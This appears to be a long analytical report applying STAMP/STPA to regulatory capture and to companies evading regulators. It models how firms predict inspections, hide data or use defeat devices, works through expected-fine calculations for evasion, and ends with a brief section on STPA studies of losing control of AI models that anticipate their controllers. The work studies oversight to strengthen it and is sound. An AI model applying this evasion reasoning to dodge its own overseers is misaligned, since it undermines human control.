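Suppose the imaginary chemical company persuades its regulator to relax an emission limit by submitting only the favourable half of its test results. If an analyst records this as pressure in the regulator's context, they are likely to recommend a regulator better able to withstand it, with more chemists and a secure budget. If the analyst instead records it as the company's unsafe control action, they have to state the constraint the company broke, perhaps that it must submit the results of every test it runs. Both recommendations could be good, since a weak regulator might fail to enforce the constraint, but more chemists won't help much if the company can still choose which results they see.

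Spencer's recommendations fit this expectation. She wants a single body to oversee finance, study how the whole system fits together, and make banks plan for the loss of any source of funding. She does not propose limits on lobbying or on banks' hiring of officials, although she had listed the banks' political power and higher pay among the circumstances regulators worked in. Her fallback proposal on bankers' pay is a limit across the whole sector, which would narrow the gap with regulators' salaries, though she proposes it for other reasons.

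She would also require banks to evaluate their own control structures regularly. This would help a bank that wanted to find its weaknesses, but would do little to stop a bank from looking for gaps in the regulator's controls.

However, Spencer says that she concentrated on regulatory measures because her thesis was about regulatory and technological change, and that firms doing a similar analysis might come up with corporate changes. She might therefore have addressed her advice to regulators even if she had recorded the banks' influence elsewhere in the analysis.

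In his hazard analysis of Japan's new system, Uesako matches possible causes of each unsafe control action with requirements to prevent them. He requires the NRA to be immune to outside pressure, and he addresses concealment by requiring periodic inspections and enough expertise. He lists the same requirements for cases in which the NRA has simply misunderstood a plant. Yet a regulator that has misunderstood a plant can ask the company to explain it, which doesn't help if the company is hiding something.

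Both requirements fall on the regulator, as one would expect from where Uesako placed the causes. But he allowed the requirements in one organisation's table to fall on others. In the NRA's table, for example, a third party must check the NRA's regulations and the Cabinet Office must check the NRA's emergency guideline. He could also have written that a power company must not conceal the state of its plant.

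His final advice to power companies is mostly about safety culture. Japan had fully opened its electricity market to competition in April 2016, and he feared that companies would cut spending on safety, so he suggested that outside experts monitor them. He tells the companies not to collude with scientists or the IAEA, but doesn't say the same about the NRA.

Leveson and colleagues recommended limits on the drug industry's influence. They added Congress's 2007 changes to their models, looked for safety requirements that nobody could yet enforce, and proposed further controls to fill the gaps. They wanted public funding for the FDA's safety office, tracking of financial ties between the industry and the clinicians who study its drugs, and limits on the industry's part in medical education and drug promotion. As examples of progress, they cite hospitals that restrict visits by sales representatives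 and a Massachusetts database of payments to doctors.

These recommendations are the best evidence, though still fairly weak, that representing influence as a variable leads to advice about that influence. Several of the limits concern doctors rather than the regulator, and the Institute of Medicine had already proposed public funding in its own report, so that idea did not require the loops.

The Vioxx models were more useful for examining the standard advice to strengthen a regulator. The 2007 law gave the FDA more powers and extra work, such as analysing new health databases and monitoring advertisements more closely. Leveson and colleagues warned that if the agency did not also get enough money and qualified staff, these changes might leave it less able to resist pressure from companies.

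The remaining two cases offer little evidence about the link between an entry and a recommendation. Pereira and colleagues make no specific recommendations, though they warn that controls could fall behind again if companies move into the oil beneath deep salt layers or if oil prices change quickly. The Walkerton analysis lists the operators' false records among their unsafe control actions. But the Walkerton Inquiry thought an earlier warning would have come from a law requiring laboratories to notify officials, a remedy that bypasses the operators instead of restraining them.

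Spencer and Uesako provide some support for the idea that a context entry leads to advice about the regulator. The other half of the idea is that listing a company's attempt to change the rules as an unsafe control action leads the analyst to propose a constraint on influence. This remains untested, because none of the five published analyses lists such an attempt among a company's unsafe control actions.

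### The limits of the sample

Five analyses are too few to establish what STAMP analysts usually do, and these five are not independent. Leveson wrote two of them with colleagues and supervised two others as master's theses. The fifth, by Pereira and colleagues in Brazil, came from outside this group, but its diagram closely follows Leveson's general one. A pattern found in all five could therefore come from her examples rather than from the theory. Finding out would require a review of the wider STAMP literature to count how often analysts examine regulators and legislatures and to compare what they record about them.

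Most of the analysts also depended on public inquiries. Uesako took his evidence of TEPCO's pressure from the parliamentary commission, and might have had none to record if the commission had not investigated it. Spencer knew Bear Stearns only from published accounts, and says that an analyst with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's access could do better. Pereira and colleagues' analysis lists no pressures on MMS, even though the Interior Department's inspector general had reported, five years before it was published, on gifts to the agency's staff and an inspector's job negotiations.

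Spencer wanted to show that CAST could work on a system with no physical parts, and Leveson and colleagues wanted to evaluate changes in drug policy. None of the analysts set out to test how STAMP handles strategy, so a missing entry may only mean that the analyst was interested in something else.

For a real test, researchers would need to decide what traces to expect before looking for them, as Heims and Moxon did for capture in their study of Vioxx. With STAMP, they could give several teams of analysts the same file on a company that had evaded its regulator. They could tell half the teams to record what the company's managers believed about the regulator, true or not, and then compare the two groups' recommendations.

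## Whether an accident analysis should record intent and capture

An analyst who records what managers expected of their regulator comes close to recording what they intended, and could easily go on to accuse them. Leveson does not want analysts to accuse anyone, and in *Engineering a Safer World* she calls blame "the enemy of safety", mostly for practical reasons.

### The case against blame

An investigator who wants a culprit works backwards from the loss and tends to stop at the first plausible person. Leveson's examples are a baggage handler in a DC-10 airliner accident and a maintenance worker at Bhopal. She reviewed reports on aerospace accidents involving software and found that most of the investigators stopped once they had blamed somebody, usually the operators. They did not explain why the operators had made their mistakes or why the software's requirements specified unsafe behaviour.

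According to Ecosyste.ms' summary of Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019), people also often hide information and deflect an investigation when it focuses on blame. The investigator then learns less about the conditions that made an action seem sensible. The summary treats phrases such as "should have" and "could have" as signs of hindsight bias, people's tendency to think they could have predicted an event once they know it happened.

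Verdicts also vary with the position of the person giving them. Leveson cites research in which people high in an organisation tended to blame workers for accidents, while people lower down tended to blame the organisation.

This is a strong case, but its point about openness also applies to companies. People who hide information because they expect punishment are predicting what an investigator will do and adjusting what the investigator sees, and a strategic firm does the same with its regulator. Leveson gives an example from a NASA system for reporting aviation incidents, where breaches of federal regulations were by far the largest category in nine years of helicopter reports. NASA's researchers suspected that people were reporting breaches to gain immunity, so the figures might not reflect how common breaches were. An analyst can recognize that the immunity rule may have affected the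 data without thinking badly of the people who filed the reports.

### Hazards that depend on bad faith

An analyst who assumes good faith is likely to miss a hazard that exists only because someone acted in bad faith. Chubu Electric's staff picked the seismic wave they wanted and then chose 19 others to make it look average. An analyst who assumed they had made an honest mistake would look for an error in the calculations, which might not contain one. The analyst would probably also make the wrong recommendation, such as clearer guidance on how the regulator checks seismic waves. That would help an honest team, but it would also show a dishonest one what to prepare.

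Leveson writes that most people "are not malicious" and do their best with the information they have, which leaves room for exceptions. Spencer and the Vioxx paper turned this reasonable presumption about individuals into a premise of the whole analysis.

STAMP can cover deliberate harm. In introductory slides from 2019, Leveson defines accidents to include intentional losses, which she associates with security. MIT-(IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015) applies CAST to a data breach at the retailer TJX. Hackers got in through a Marshalls store whose wireless network used encryption publicly known to be weak, and they stole employees' account information.

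But those hackers came from outside the company, which wanted to keep them out and had good reason to find out how they got in. A regulated company that deceives its regulator is part of the control structure and supplies much of the feedback, and its staff are among the main witnesses after an accident. The intentions also differ, because the hackers wanted to steal the data, whereas Volkswagen wanted to sell cars and the pollution was a side effect.

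### Modelling incentives without judging anyone

A defender of Leveson's approach could reply that analysts can study incentives without judging people's characters. Leveson wants an accident model to examine "the possible goals and motives behind human behavior", and the summary of her handbook lists individual self-interest, regulation and insurance among the social controls on a system.

The imaginary chemical company shows how this would work. Suppose its scrubber costs $10,000 a day to run, the fine for switching it off is $1 million, and an inspector arrives unannounced on 2 per cent of days. Each day with the scrubber off carries an expected fine of

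0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000

so even a manager who cares only about money will keep it running. If the manager knows the inspection dates, the expected fine on every other day is zero, and the same manager will switch it off. The calculation predicts evasion without calling anybody dishonest.

Now suppose that staff at the gate can delay an inspector while somebody restarts the scrubber, and that this works on three visits out of four. The expected fine falls to

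0.02 × 0.25 × $1,000,000 = $5,000

and unannounced inspections no longer deter the manager. The manager's motives haven't changed, but the company has one more option. An analyst can therefore model incentives without judging anyone, provided that concealment is on the list of things the company might do. An assumption of good faith does its damage by taking concealment off that list. The Vioxx models, for example, left out studies that a company chose not to run.

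### Culpable, deliberate or responsive to oversight

People who argue about blame often merge three questions that can have different answers: whether somebody is culpable, whether the conduct was deliberate, and whether it was a response to oversight.

| Conduct | Culpable? | Deliberate? | Response to oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen orders software that detects emissions tests | Yes; the company pleaded guilty | Yes | Yes |
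| The software switches on the full emissions controls during a test | No | No | Yes |
| Somebody reports their own breach to NASA to gain immunity | Not for reporting it | Yes | Yes |
| Investment banks ask for the SEC as their supervisor | They broke no rule by asking | Yes | Yes |
| A driver speeds home in a snowstorm to cook for guests | Probably | Yes | No |
| A maintenance crew gradually neglects a scrubber | Perhaps | No | No |

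To model a strategic firm, an analyst has to predict how it will respond if the regulator changes its tests, penalties or timetable. Knowing who is culpable doesn't help, because the person reporting to NASA responds to oversight just as Volkswagen did. Knowing whether the conduct was deliberate isn't enough either. The driver in Leveson's snowstorm example speeds deliberately but isn't thinking about the police, and Volkswagen's engine software had no intentions but behaved differently when regulators used a test it did not recognise.

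Responses to oversight are also easier to observe than motives. Leveson uses an example from the psychologist Jacques Leplat to show that an investigator cannot observe motives directly. A worker may be sweeping the floor because it is dirty, because the supervisor is there, or because a machine has broken down and there is nothing else to do. But if the sweeping stops only on days when the supervisor stays away, the worker was probably sweeping because the supervisor was there, whatever the worker says.

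An analyst cannot rerun an accident, but the records often allow a similar comparison, between how a company performed when it was being checked and how it performed at other times. Bear Stearns had a smaller balance sheet at the end of a quarter than at the end of an average month, and Volkswagen's cars emitted less pollution when tested on rollers than on the road. An analyst can make these comparisons without a confession and without deciding whose intention counts as the company's, which is difficult when staff disagree, as Merck's scientists did.

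Evidence of intent is worth keeping because it can show how a company would adapt to future changes. Managers who planned one evasion will probably look for another. An analyst can record a manager's e-mail as evidence of what the manager expected the regulator to do, without deciding how much punishment the manager deserves.

Somebody has to decide whether wrongdoing was deliberate. MiP's *In place of fear*, published by a British union for health service managers, reports experts' concern that an entirely blame-free approach could let staff escape responsibility for deliberate wrongdoing. The usual alternative is a "just culture". SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto*, written for European aviation, defines this as one in which people are not punished for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated.

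A just culture is a good way to decide whom to punish, but it would miss some strategic behaviour. For example, the investment banks broke no rules when they sought the supervisor they expected to be more lenient. A just culture also requires somebody to judge whether a violation was wilful. If the accident analysts make that judgement, witnesses have a reason to mislead them, so it is better to leave it to an employer, a regulator or a court.

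### Why capture is hard to establish

Capture is harder to establish than a response to oversight, because the analyst has to show what the company did to its regulator and whether the public lost by it. Carpenter and Moss require the shift towards the industry's interest to be consistent or repeated, and they set three standards for proving capture:

1. State what the public interest was, in a form that other people could show to be mistaken.
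2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry acted with this aim, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Their test for capture requires more than a motive. They quote a P. D. James character who observed that every death was suspicious "if one looked only at motive". They accept that the test will miss some real capture. The American case that comes closest to passing is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline business, but they find the proof of the industry's action and intent incomplete even in that case.

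They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Regulation that industry influence has made worse may still leave the public better off than no regulation, so a finding of capture is not automatically a reason to abolish the rules or the agency.

The law professor Cary Coglianese explains in an essay for *Regulation scholarship in crisis?* (Lodge, 2016) why each step in proving regulatory capture is difficult. Researchers can observe lobbying but can't directly observe its influence, so they have to estimate what the regulator would have done without the lobbying.

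The industry's benefit is ambiguous too. Suppose a proposed rule would cost an industry $30 billion, and lobbying reduces this to $3 billion. The industry is $27 billion better off than under the proposal but $3 billion worse off than with no rule.

Lobbying that weakens a rule doesn't necessarily harm the public, either. Suppose the original rule would have cost $30 billion and prevented $10 billion of harm, while the weaker one costs $3 billion and prevents $6 billion. Lobbying has then turned a net loss of $20 billion into a net gain of $3 billion. With different figures, the same lobbying could have harmed the public. People also disagree about what capture looks like. Coglianese observes that the political left sees it in lax rules, while the right sees it in strict rules that burden small firms and new competitors.

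A STAMP analyst has already defined a safety constraint, so they can check whether a rule change weakened its enforcement without working out what the public interest required overall. Weaker enforcement doesn't by itself show capture, because a tighter constraint can also have drawbacks, as it does in drug regulation.

A weak rule can have other causes. Coglianese mentions laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence, and an agency may also lack staff or be following its elected leaders. If a regulator's scientists propose limiting a pollutant to 50 units and the agency sets the limit at 100, different evidence would support each explanation.

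| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The limit rose after companies asked for it, with no new scientific reason | A draft written before any company made contact already said 100 |
| Scarce resources | The agency could not check the companies' figures, and was equally lax where no company objected | It found staff for work that companies wanted |
| Honest error | Independent experts made the same mistake, and the agency corrected it when better data arrived | Officials had better data and set it aside |
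| Political choice | Elected politicians openly asked for cheaper rules, and other agencies relaxed theirs too | Politicians gave no such instruction |

These explanations can overlap. An industry that lobbies for a smaller inspectorate helps cause the staff shortage. A political choice may also result from lobbying, and Carrigan's account of the MMS does not rule this out. An apparently honest error may be cultural capture, though Carpenter and Moss would count it as capture only if companies had set out to shape officials' assumptions.

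Drafts, letters and meeting records can establish the order of events, which is often the most useful evidence. An analyst who cannot get these documents can still record that the companies made a request and that the rule later changed, without stating the cause. The analyst can then recommend measures that would help under several explanations. For example, publishing every draft of a rule with the comments on it would make capture easier to detect and let outsiders correct honest errors.

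Leveson's approach to causes supports this. She cites the safety researcher William Haddon, who argued that countermeasures should not depend on which cause was most important. In his view, engineers should look for factors that they can control, that are easy to change, and whose change would prevent many kinds of accident.

### Power and politics

Haddon's advice has a political drawback. Retraining inspectors is much easier than restricting a large company's lobbying, so an analyst who prefers whatever is easiest to change will tend to leave powerful organisations alone. This could happen even if the analyst doubted their good faith.

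In 2015 the criminologist Steve Tombs made a broader charge, that scholars of regulation, particularly those at a research centre at the London School of Economics, uncritically endorsed neoliberal government and ignored "power, capital class and even crime". Lodge, who directed the centre, called this "conspirational punditry" but agreed that it should prompt some reflection. He suggested that scholars might suffer from "conceptual capture", in which certain models dominate because challenging them would put people's careers at risk.

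Tombs's criticism fits STAMP only in part, as he was not writing about accident models. Leveson includes legislatures and government agencies in her account of accidents, and she attributes the decline of the Space Shuttle programme to economic and political pressures. She wanted a model that would force analysts to consider such factors. Some earlier accident reports had considered them, but she thought this depended on the personalities involved in the investigation.

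An analyst can list political pressure without identifying who applied it. Height in a STAMP diagram represents authority, but much of a company's power comes from other sources, such as the jobs it provides, its ability to move elsewhere, or expertise the regulator lacks. Leveson notes that people sometimes reshape their surroundings to suit themselves instead of adapting to them. A company that gets its rules rewritten is doing this, but she goes on to discuss adaptation to cost pressure.

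Researchers studying hazardous industries have also recently questioned how far the state still exercises authority directly over companies. Le Coze and Journé collect studies of regulators and the companies they oversee in *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* (2024). In the opening chapter, Jean-Christophe Le Coze describes a shift from hierarchies to networks, in which governments share regulation with private bodies and rely more on standards, audits and certification.

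He sets out three interpretations of this shift. The critical one is that multinational companies pressed governments to lighten their burdens, and states became too weak to restrain them. A more practical one is that detailed rules could not keep up with technology or with the variety of companies they covered. The third is that the risks changed. For example, food supply chains now cross continents, and regulators adopted audits and certification to cope with their scale. An analyst therefore cannot infer capture just because a company largely regulates itself.

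Le Coze's example of French industrial plants shows how a network can complicate a control structure. The operator of a hazardous plant must submit a safety case explaining how it controls its risks. Outside consultants usually write this document. Government inspectors may ask for a critical review by another expert, but the operator selects and hires that expert.

Le Coze does not present this as a fault, and the reviewers may be independent in practice. A STAMP analyst should still draw both the operator's contract with the reviewer and the review that reaches the inspectors, because a reviewer who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. The inspectors could test whether this matters by choosing the reviewer themselves for a random sample of plants. If those reviews found many more problems than the others, the likely reason would be that operators usually choose their own reviewers.

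## Redrawing the company as a controller of its regulator

When the operator of a French plant hires the expert who reviews its safety case, it has some control over what the inspectors read. STAMP's usual diagram shows a company controlling only what is below it. To show the company's influence over its regulator, an analyst has to add a second loop, in which the company is the controller and the regulator is the controlled process. STAMP already has all the parts for such a loop.

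### Building the second loop

As a controller, the imaginary chemical company needs a goal, which here is to limit the cost of regulation. This is an ordinary commercial aim, and the company can pursue it honestly, for instance by showing the regulator a cheaper way to clean the exhaust.

The controlled process is only part of the agency. The company can't give officials orders, but it may be able to change where and how closely inspectors look, what officials believe about the plant, and what the rules require. Sometimes it can also change which agency regulates it.

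| What the company tries to change | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's attention | Preparing the plant for expected visits; hinting to an inspector about a job | Dates and routes of past inspections |
| The regulator's beliefs | Disclosing only favourable test results; hiring former officials who know what reviewers check | Questions that officials ask; permit decisions |
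| The regulator's rules | Lobbying; offering to draft the technical standard | Draft rules; hearings |
| Which regulator it has | Changing its legal form or location | How each agency treats other companies |

The last row differs from the others because the company replaces the process instead of adjusting it.

The company also needs a process model, which consists of its beliefs about the regulator. The managers' correct knowledge of the inspection dates belongs in this model, just as the recorded temperature belongs in a thermostat's. More accurate forecasts give the managers better control over what the regulator sees.

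When the company is drawn as a controller of its regulator, many of the arrows between them need two labels. An emissions report is feedback in the official loop and may also be a control action in the company's loop. An inspection gives the regulator information about the plant, and the company also learns about the regulator from the inspection's timing. The analyst therefore needs few new arrows, but has to ask what the sender of each existing arrow wants the recipient to do.

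Earlier work also uses "control" this loosely. Leveson and colleagues say that even professional associations' policies may control safety, and lobbying fits their definition of a control channel. Spencer treated the market, which nobody runs, as a controller of Bear Stearns.

In this loop, an unsafe influence is an action by the company that leads its regulator to an unsafe control action. STPA's four types of unsafe control action help an analyst search for such influences. The chemical company might withhold a test that shows a leak, or send a false log. It might send an accurate result too late, after the regulator has renewed its permit. Or it might prolong a dispute over a repair order for a year while the plant keeps running. *Thinking in Systems, Sifting Through Simulations* (Simone, Nakhal Akel and colleagues, 2023) describes a security version of STPA that already applies the four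 types to feedback as well as to commands, so extending them to a company's influence on its regulator is a small change.

### Three unsafe influences on the offshore regulator

The record of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw BP's Macondo well, contains enough to derive three unsafe influences and a constraint against each.

| Unsafe influence | What the agency might then do | Constraint |
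|---|---|---|
| A drilling company fills in part of an inspector's checklist | Pass equipment that nobody independent has examined | Only the inspector may write the record, and a second inspector must repeat a random sample of visits |
| A company discusses a job with an inspector who is checking its platforms | Overlook breaches there | The company must notify the agency before any such talks, and the inspector must stop inspecting that company |
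| Companies say that nobody can improve blowout preventers, and disregard earlier failures | Keep an outdated requirement | A company that calls a safety measure unworkable must submit all its test and failure data, and the agency must be able to order an independent trial |

These are hazards to guard against, as in an STPA, not findings about what caused the blowout. The constraint on claims about blowout preventers would be useful even if the companies believed their claims, because complete failure data also corrects honest mistakes.

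The agency is a poor choice to enforce these constraints alone, because if companies have already won over its staff, the staff will be least strict about the rules meant to prevent that. The Interior Department's inspector general, who uncovered the episodes with the checklists and the job, could receive the results of the repeated inspections and the notices of job talks. The analyst would then draw the inspector general above the agency, with feedback that bypasses the agency's managers.

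The principal-agent model, economists' standard way to analyse self-interested subordinates, is also usually applied from the top down. A principal engages an agent whose effort it cannot fully observe, so the agent may do less than the principal wants. Hickox (2014), in *Negative Externalities and Environmental Regulation*, an undergraduate thesis, applied the model to the Deepwater Horizon, with the government as principal to BP, BP as principal to Transocean and Halliburton, and BP and Transocean as principals to their employees. Unlike a plain control diagram, the model includes the agent's own aims and the inability of regulators onshore to see how much care a rig's crew is taking. But in these relationships the agent decides only how hard to work under the contract and does not try to change the principal.

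Her history of the regulator suggests where to look for attempts to do that. A 1978 law exempted leases in the Gulf of Mexico from a requirement for development and production plans, which in effect also exempted them from environmental impact statements. She quotes the National Commission that investigated the spill on "the powerful commercial interests that opposed more stringent safety regulation" and on regulators who lacked the resources to resist them. An analyst using the second loop would ask who sought the Gulf exemption and what they told Congress. The exemption is only a lead until someone answers those questions, so it does not yet belong in the table.

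### When a company can buy back its old odds

Suppose that complying with a rule costs a company $10 million, the fine for breaking it is $50 million, and the regulator detects 10 per cent of breaches. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The expected cost of evasion is

0.10 × $50 million = $5 million

so evasion is cheaper than compliance. The regulator then hires more inspectors and raises the chance of detection to 30 per cent. Evasion now costs

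0.30 × $50 million = $15 million

and compliance is the cheaper choice. An analyst who takes the detection rate as something the regulator sets would stop here and recommend the inspectors.

But suppose that for $2 million the company can bring the chance of detection back to 10 per cent, perhaps by hiring consultants who can predict inspections. Evasion then costs

$2 million + 0.10 × $50 million = $7 million

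and it pays again. The regulator has paid for inspectors, the company has paid for consultants, and the breach continues.

The mistake was to treat the detection rate as fixed. The 30 per cent rate applies only if the company does nothing in response, but the actual rate depends on what both the company and the regulator do. In the earlier example of staff who delay an inspector at the gate, the delay cost the company nothing. When a countermeasure does cost money, its cost determines how far it must lower the detection rate. The company would pay up to $5 million to bring the rate back to 10 per cent. If it spends $2 million, it only has to get the rate below 16 per cent for evasion to be profitable.

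The regulator may also misread its own statistics if it overestimates its detection rate. If 100 such companies all evade and the true detection rate is 10 per cent, it will catch about 10 of them. Officials who believe the rate is 30 per cent will wrongly infer that about 33 companies are evading and the other 67 have started to comply.

A bigger fine helps, but less than it seems to. With a $90 million fine, evasion using the $2 million countermeasure costs $11 million, so the company complies. But if the company could instead spend $5 million to cut the chance of detection to 5 per cent, evasion would cost $9.5 million and again be cheaper than complying. The more expensive countermeasure was not worth buying at the old fine, but the larger fine made it so. Making detection hard to undo avoids this problem, for example by adding a measurement that costs more to foil than complying does.

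Leveson and colleagues warn more generally that the pressures a reform leaves in place can defeat it through "unintended and counterbalancing actions" by the people it affects. The example quantifies one such action.

It also depends on several assumptions. The company is risk neutral, meaning that it regards a 10 per cent chance of losing $50 million as just as bad as losing $5 million for certain. A company that such a fine would bankrupt might comply even if evasion costs less on average. The company also knows the odds and decides as a single person would, with no employee who refuses or informs. The fine is its only penalty, with no prosecutions for concealment and no accidents to pay for. The regulator never notices the countermeasure and responds. Most of these assumptions make evasion look more attractive than it often is. However, managers who expect to leave before any fine arrives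 may not count it at all, and omitting this makes evasion look less attractive.

### Extensions for change and for attack

Several published extensions of STAMP could supply part of what the second loop needs.

System dynamics, which Leveson and colleagues used for Vioxx, can represent the consultants as a balancing loop. More inspection raises the expected fine, a higher expected fine raises spending on countermeasures, and that spending lowers detection. The modeller can also include the delay before companies adapt. If they take a year, an evaluation after six months will make the new inspectors look successful. However, the modeller decides beforehand how companies react, so the model will not reveal a countermeasure the modeller has not thought of. The Vioxx study traced only the direction of influences, so it does not show that such a model can measure their size.

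STPA-Sec is a version of STPA for deliberate attacks, especially on computer systems. Young and Leveson (2013) introduced it in *Systems thinking for safety and security* to shift attention from threats to the vulnerable states they exploit. The analyst follows the usual STPA steps and adds deliberate acts at the end, when working out how a controller might come to do something unsafe. For the chemical company, a vulnerable state would exist if the regulator's only emissions figures came from the company's own log. An analyst can find and remove that weakness without deciding whether these managers would forge anything.

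Simone and colleagues' review of the method lists uses on a drone, a space system, a refuelling aircraft, a small electrical grid and a self-driving vehicle. These uses are reasonable evidence that designers can derive security requirements with the method, but none concerns a company and its regulator. Unlike a drone's owner, a company that profits from a weak emissions log will not fix it once somebody points it out, so the analyst must assign the repair to somebody else.

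Simone and colleagues added simulation to STPA-Sec to measure how well a system withstands an attack and recovers, using a hypothetical plant that makes drinking water from seawater as their example. A similar simulation could help a regulator rank unsafe influences by how much harm each would do before anyone noticed. Simone and colleagues also report a criticism that STPA-Sec neglects information security issues such as confidentiality. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* addresses this by tracing the flow of data, and compares the two approaches on a digital car key. The data-flow approach would suit evasion well, because an analyst could trace an emissions figure from the sensor in the scrubber to the regulator's desk and list everyone able to change it on the way. However, a single comparison on a car key doesn't establish that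 this approach would uncover more than STPA-Sec.

The closest match to a deceptive company comes from nuclear safeguards, the checks meant to stop states from diverting nuclear material to weapons. *Using Systems Theory to Address Complex Challenges to International Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Williams, 2018) studies a hypothetical shipment of spent fuel. After the train derails, agents of a state attack it while posing as terrorists. They take enough plutonium for a possible bomb, then set off an explosion that releases radiation. By making the theft look like terrorism, the state controls what the inspectors will conclude.

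Williams analysed the case with STPA and with a simulation that branches as events unfold. The simulation includes interactions that separate studies of safety and security would miss. For example, telling the local police about the shipment brings help sooner but may leak the route. Experts at Sandia National Laboratories, where Williams worked, found no glaring mistakes in the scenario, but their review tested its plausibility and not its ability to predict events. The scenario also fixes the deception in advance, so the simulated state does not look for a different disguise when the safeguards improve.

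In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis Tools for Nuclear Materials Safeguards Evaluation*, Charlton, Williams and Beauvais (2019) worked on the opposite problem of telling an innocent fault from a diversion of nuclear material. They used STPA to find upsets at a hypothetical fuel reprocessing plant that could falsely suggest a diversion or hide a real one, then modelled the upsets by computer. They conclude that the pattern each upset leaves could help inspectors resolve anomalies. A regulator could try this with the chemical company by comparing a suspicious run of readings with what a blocked sensor would produce.

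### Games and simulated agents

Game theory adds what a control diagram most obviously lacks, a company that chooses how to act based on what the regulator may do. *A STAMP-Game model for accident analysis in oil and gas industry* (Meng, An and colleagues, 2024) combines game theory with STAMP to study the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, a British oil depot. A storage tank overflowed after its gauge and high-level switch failed. The gauge had already failed 14 times since August that year.

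Meng and colleagues first made STAMP entries for nine parties, from the depot's control room up to its board of directors. They then set up a game between a supervisor and a company. The supervisor chooses full or partial supervision, and the company chooses full or partial protection. Partial protection saves the company money but exposes it to fines and makes an accident more likely. If supervision is also partial, the company expects to pay only a share of those fines. They call this share the supervisory intensity and set it at 80 per cent.

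At the equilibrium of the game, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The supervisor chooses full supervision just often enough that the company does equally well with either level of protection. The paper therefore advises regulators to keep changing strategy so that companies find it hard to predict, advice that the five earlier STAMP analyses did not give. Unpredictable inspections would make the consultants in the detection example less useful.

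The evidence for the model is weak. Meng and colleagues took the fines from Chinese law, although the accident was British, and assumed several other values. None of the nine parties is a government regulator. The results are also extremely sensitive to the figures. According to the paper's equation, a rise of less than 7 per cent in the cost of full protection, from about 362,000 to 387,000 yuan, takes the supervisor from never choosing full supervision to always choosing it. Meng and colleagues found their conclusions consistent with the accident investigation, but conclusions as general as "larger fines encourage protection" would be consistent with many accidents. They acknowledge that the model needs more convincing data and more case studies.

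For this report, the main gap is that the company cannot change the supervisory intensity. Meng and colleagues write that a company may take risks, "hoping to evade the supervision", but the game includes no move for doing so. Such a move would be easy to add. Their figures imply that, under partial supervision, cutting the intensity from 80 to 40 per cent would save a company that chose partial protection about 9,700 yuan in expected fines, so the company would gain from any way of cutting it that cost less than that.

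*Application of game theory in risk management of urban natural gas pipelines* adds the public as a third player. It uses a game to estimate how much the government, the pipeline companies and the public would each take part in managing risk, then feeds the results into a system dynamics simulation to see whether their behaviour becomes stable. A model like this could show how quickly companies undo an increase in inspection, but its results would be evidence about the model, and somebody would still have to compare them with what companies do.

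Both games treat a company as a single player. In agent-based simulation, the modeller instead gives many simulated people their own rules of behaviour and observes how the whole organisation behaves. *A Systemic Approach to Organizational Safety Modeling and Analysis* describes an organisation's properties as emerging from local interactions. Stroeve, Sharpanskykh and Kirwan (2011), in *Agent-based organizational modelling for analysis of safety culture*, applied the approach to an air traffic control provider. Most earlier assessments of safety culture in that field had relied on questionnaires.

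An agent-based model would suit a company like Merck, whose scientists disagreed with one another. It could also show evasion that nobody planned as a whole, as when one department schedules maintenance just before inspections and another sends the regulator only the readings taken just after maintenance. But agent-based work on safety has developed largely separately from STAMP, and a model of one air traffic organisation is not evidence about how a company and its regulator adapt to each other.

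### Objections to the second loop

STAMP diagrams are readable because a controller's height in the diagram shows its authority. If a diagram shows the regulator and the company controlling each other, a reader can no longer tell who answers to whom. By Leveson and Thomas's test, the company only influences the regulator. An analyst can accept this, leave the official diagram unchanged and draw the company's loop in a separate diagram, using "influence" wherever this section uses "control". The analyst would still ask the same questions about goals, forecasts and feedback. The separate diagram would not excuse officials, because their duties remain in the official one and giving way to a company is still an unsafe control action if it leads to a hazard.

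Clutter in the diagram is a harder problem, because almost everyone in a large system influences almost everyone else. To limit it, the analyst could draw a second loop only where a company stands to gain from influencing the regulator, has some means of doing so, and can see whether it worked. Even then, the diagram won't show where the two loops settle when each side keeps adjusting to the other. To work that out, the analyst needs a game-theory model or a simulation, and the figures in either are open to doubt.

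Another objection is that the analyst has to guess the company's motives. An analyst looking for hazards in advance need only assume that the company would rather pay less. In the detection example, the regulator needs to know whether anyone could bring detection back to 10 per cent for less than $5 million, and it could find out by paying a former plant manager to try. But to work out the $5 million limit, it needs a reasonable estimate of compliance costs, which often comes mainly from the company. After an accident, the analyst can compare the company's conduct with and without oversight, but the records are sometimes inconclusive. The entry should then describe the influence as possible and leave the motive open.

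If a regulator wrongly treats an honest company as an opponent, the company may stop volunteering information, and the regulator will know less than before.

This is most worrying for ordinary consultation, which can look just like an attempt at control. The chemical company's engineers may tell the regulator that a proposed limit would force them to shut down the scrubber for cleaning every week, releasing more gas overall. They have an interest in saying so, but they may be right. Advice that improves a rule is not an unsafe influence by definition, because it does not lead to an unsafe control action. But the regulator has to decide before it knows how the rule will turn out, so the constraints should govern how companies consult, not stop them from consulting. The offshore constraint on claims about blowout preventers lets companies argue that a measure is unworkable, provided they also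 submit the evidence against their claim.

Analysts should also check whether a constraint on influence undermines safety. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a method that combines STPA with an American government framework of threats and vulnerabilities, and automatically looks for conflicts between safety limits and security limits. For example, a ban on private meetings with officials might conflict with engineers' need to report a defect early and in confidence. Requiring officials to record each meeting and publish the record once the defect is fixed would limit influence and still let engineers report in confidence.

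None of these constraints would stop an industry that tells the truth, submits all its data, lobbies in the open and wins a weaker rule because it can afford more lobbyists than anyone else. The analyst can draw the industry's influence as a control loop and record that the rule changed, but STAMP cannot settle the political question of whether companies should have so much influence.

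## What the company cases show about AI developers and AI models

Several researchers have used STPA to look for ways people could lose control of an AI system. In their studies, the controlled process is an AI model that may predict what its controller will do. None of the five company analyses represented a controlled process this way. The AI studies describe the company that built the model as having competitors and deadlines, but no plans for dealing with a regulator.

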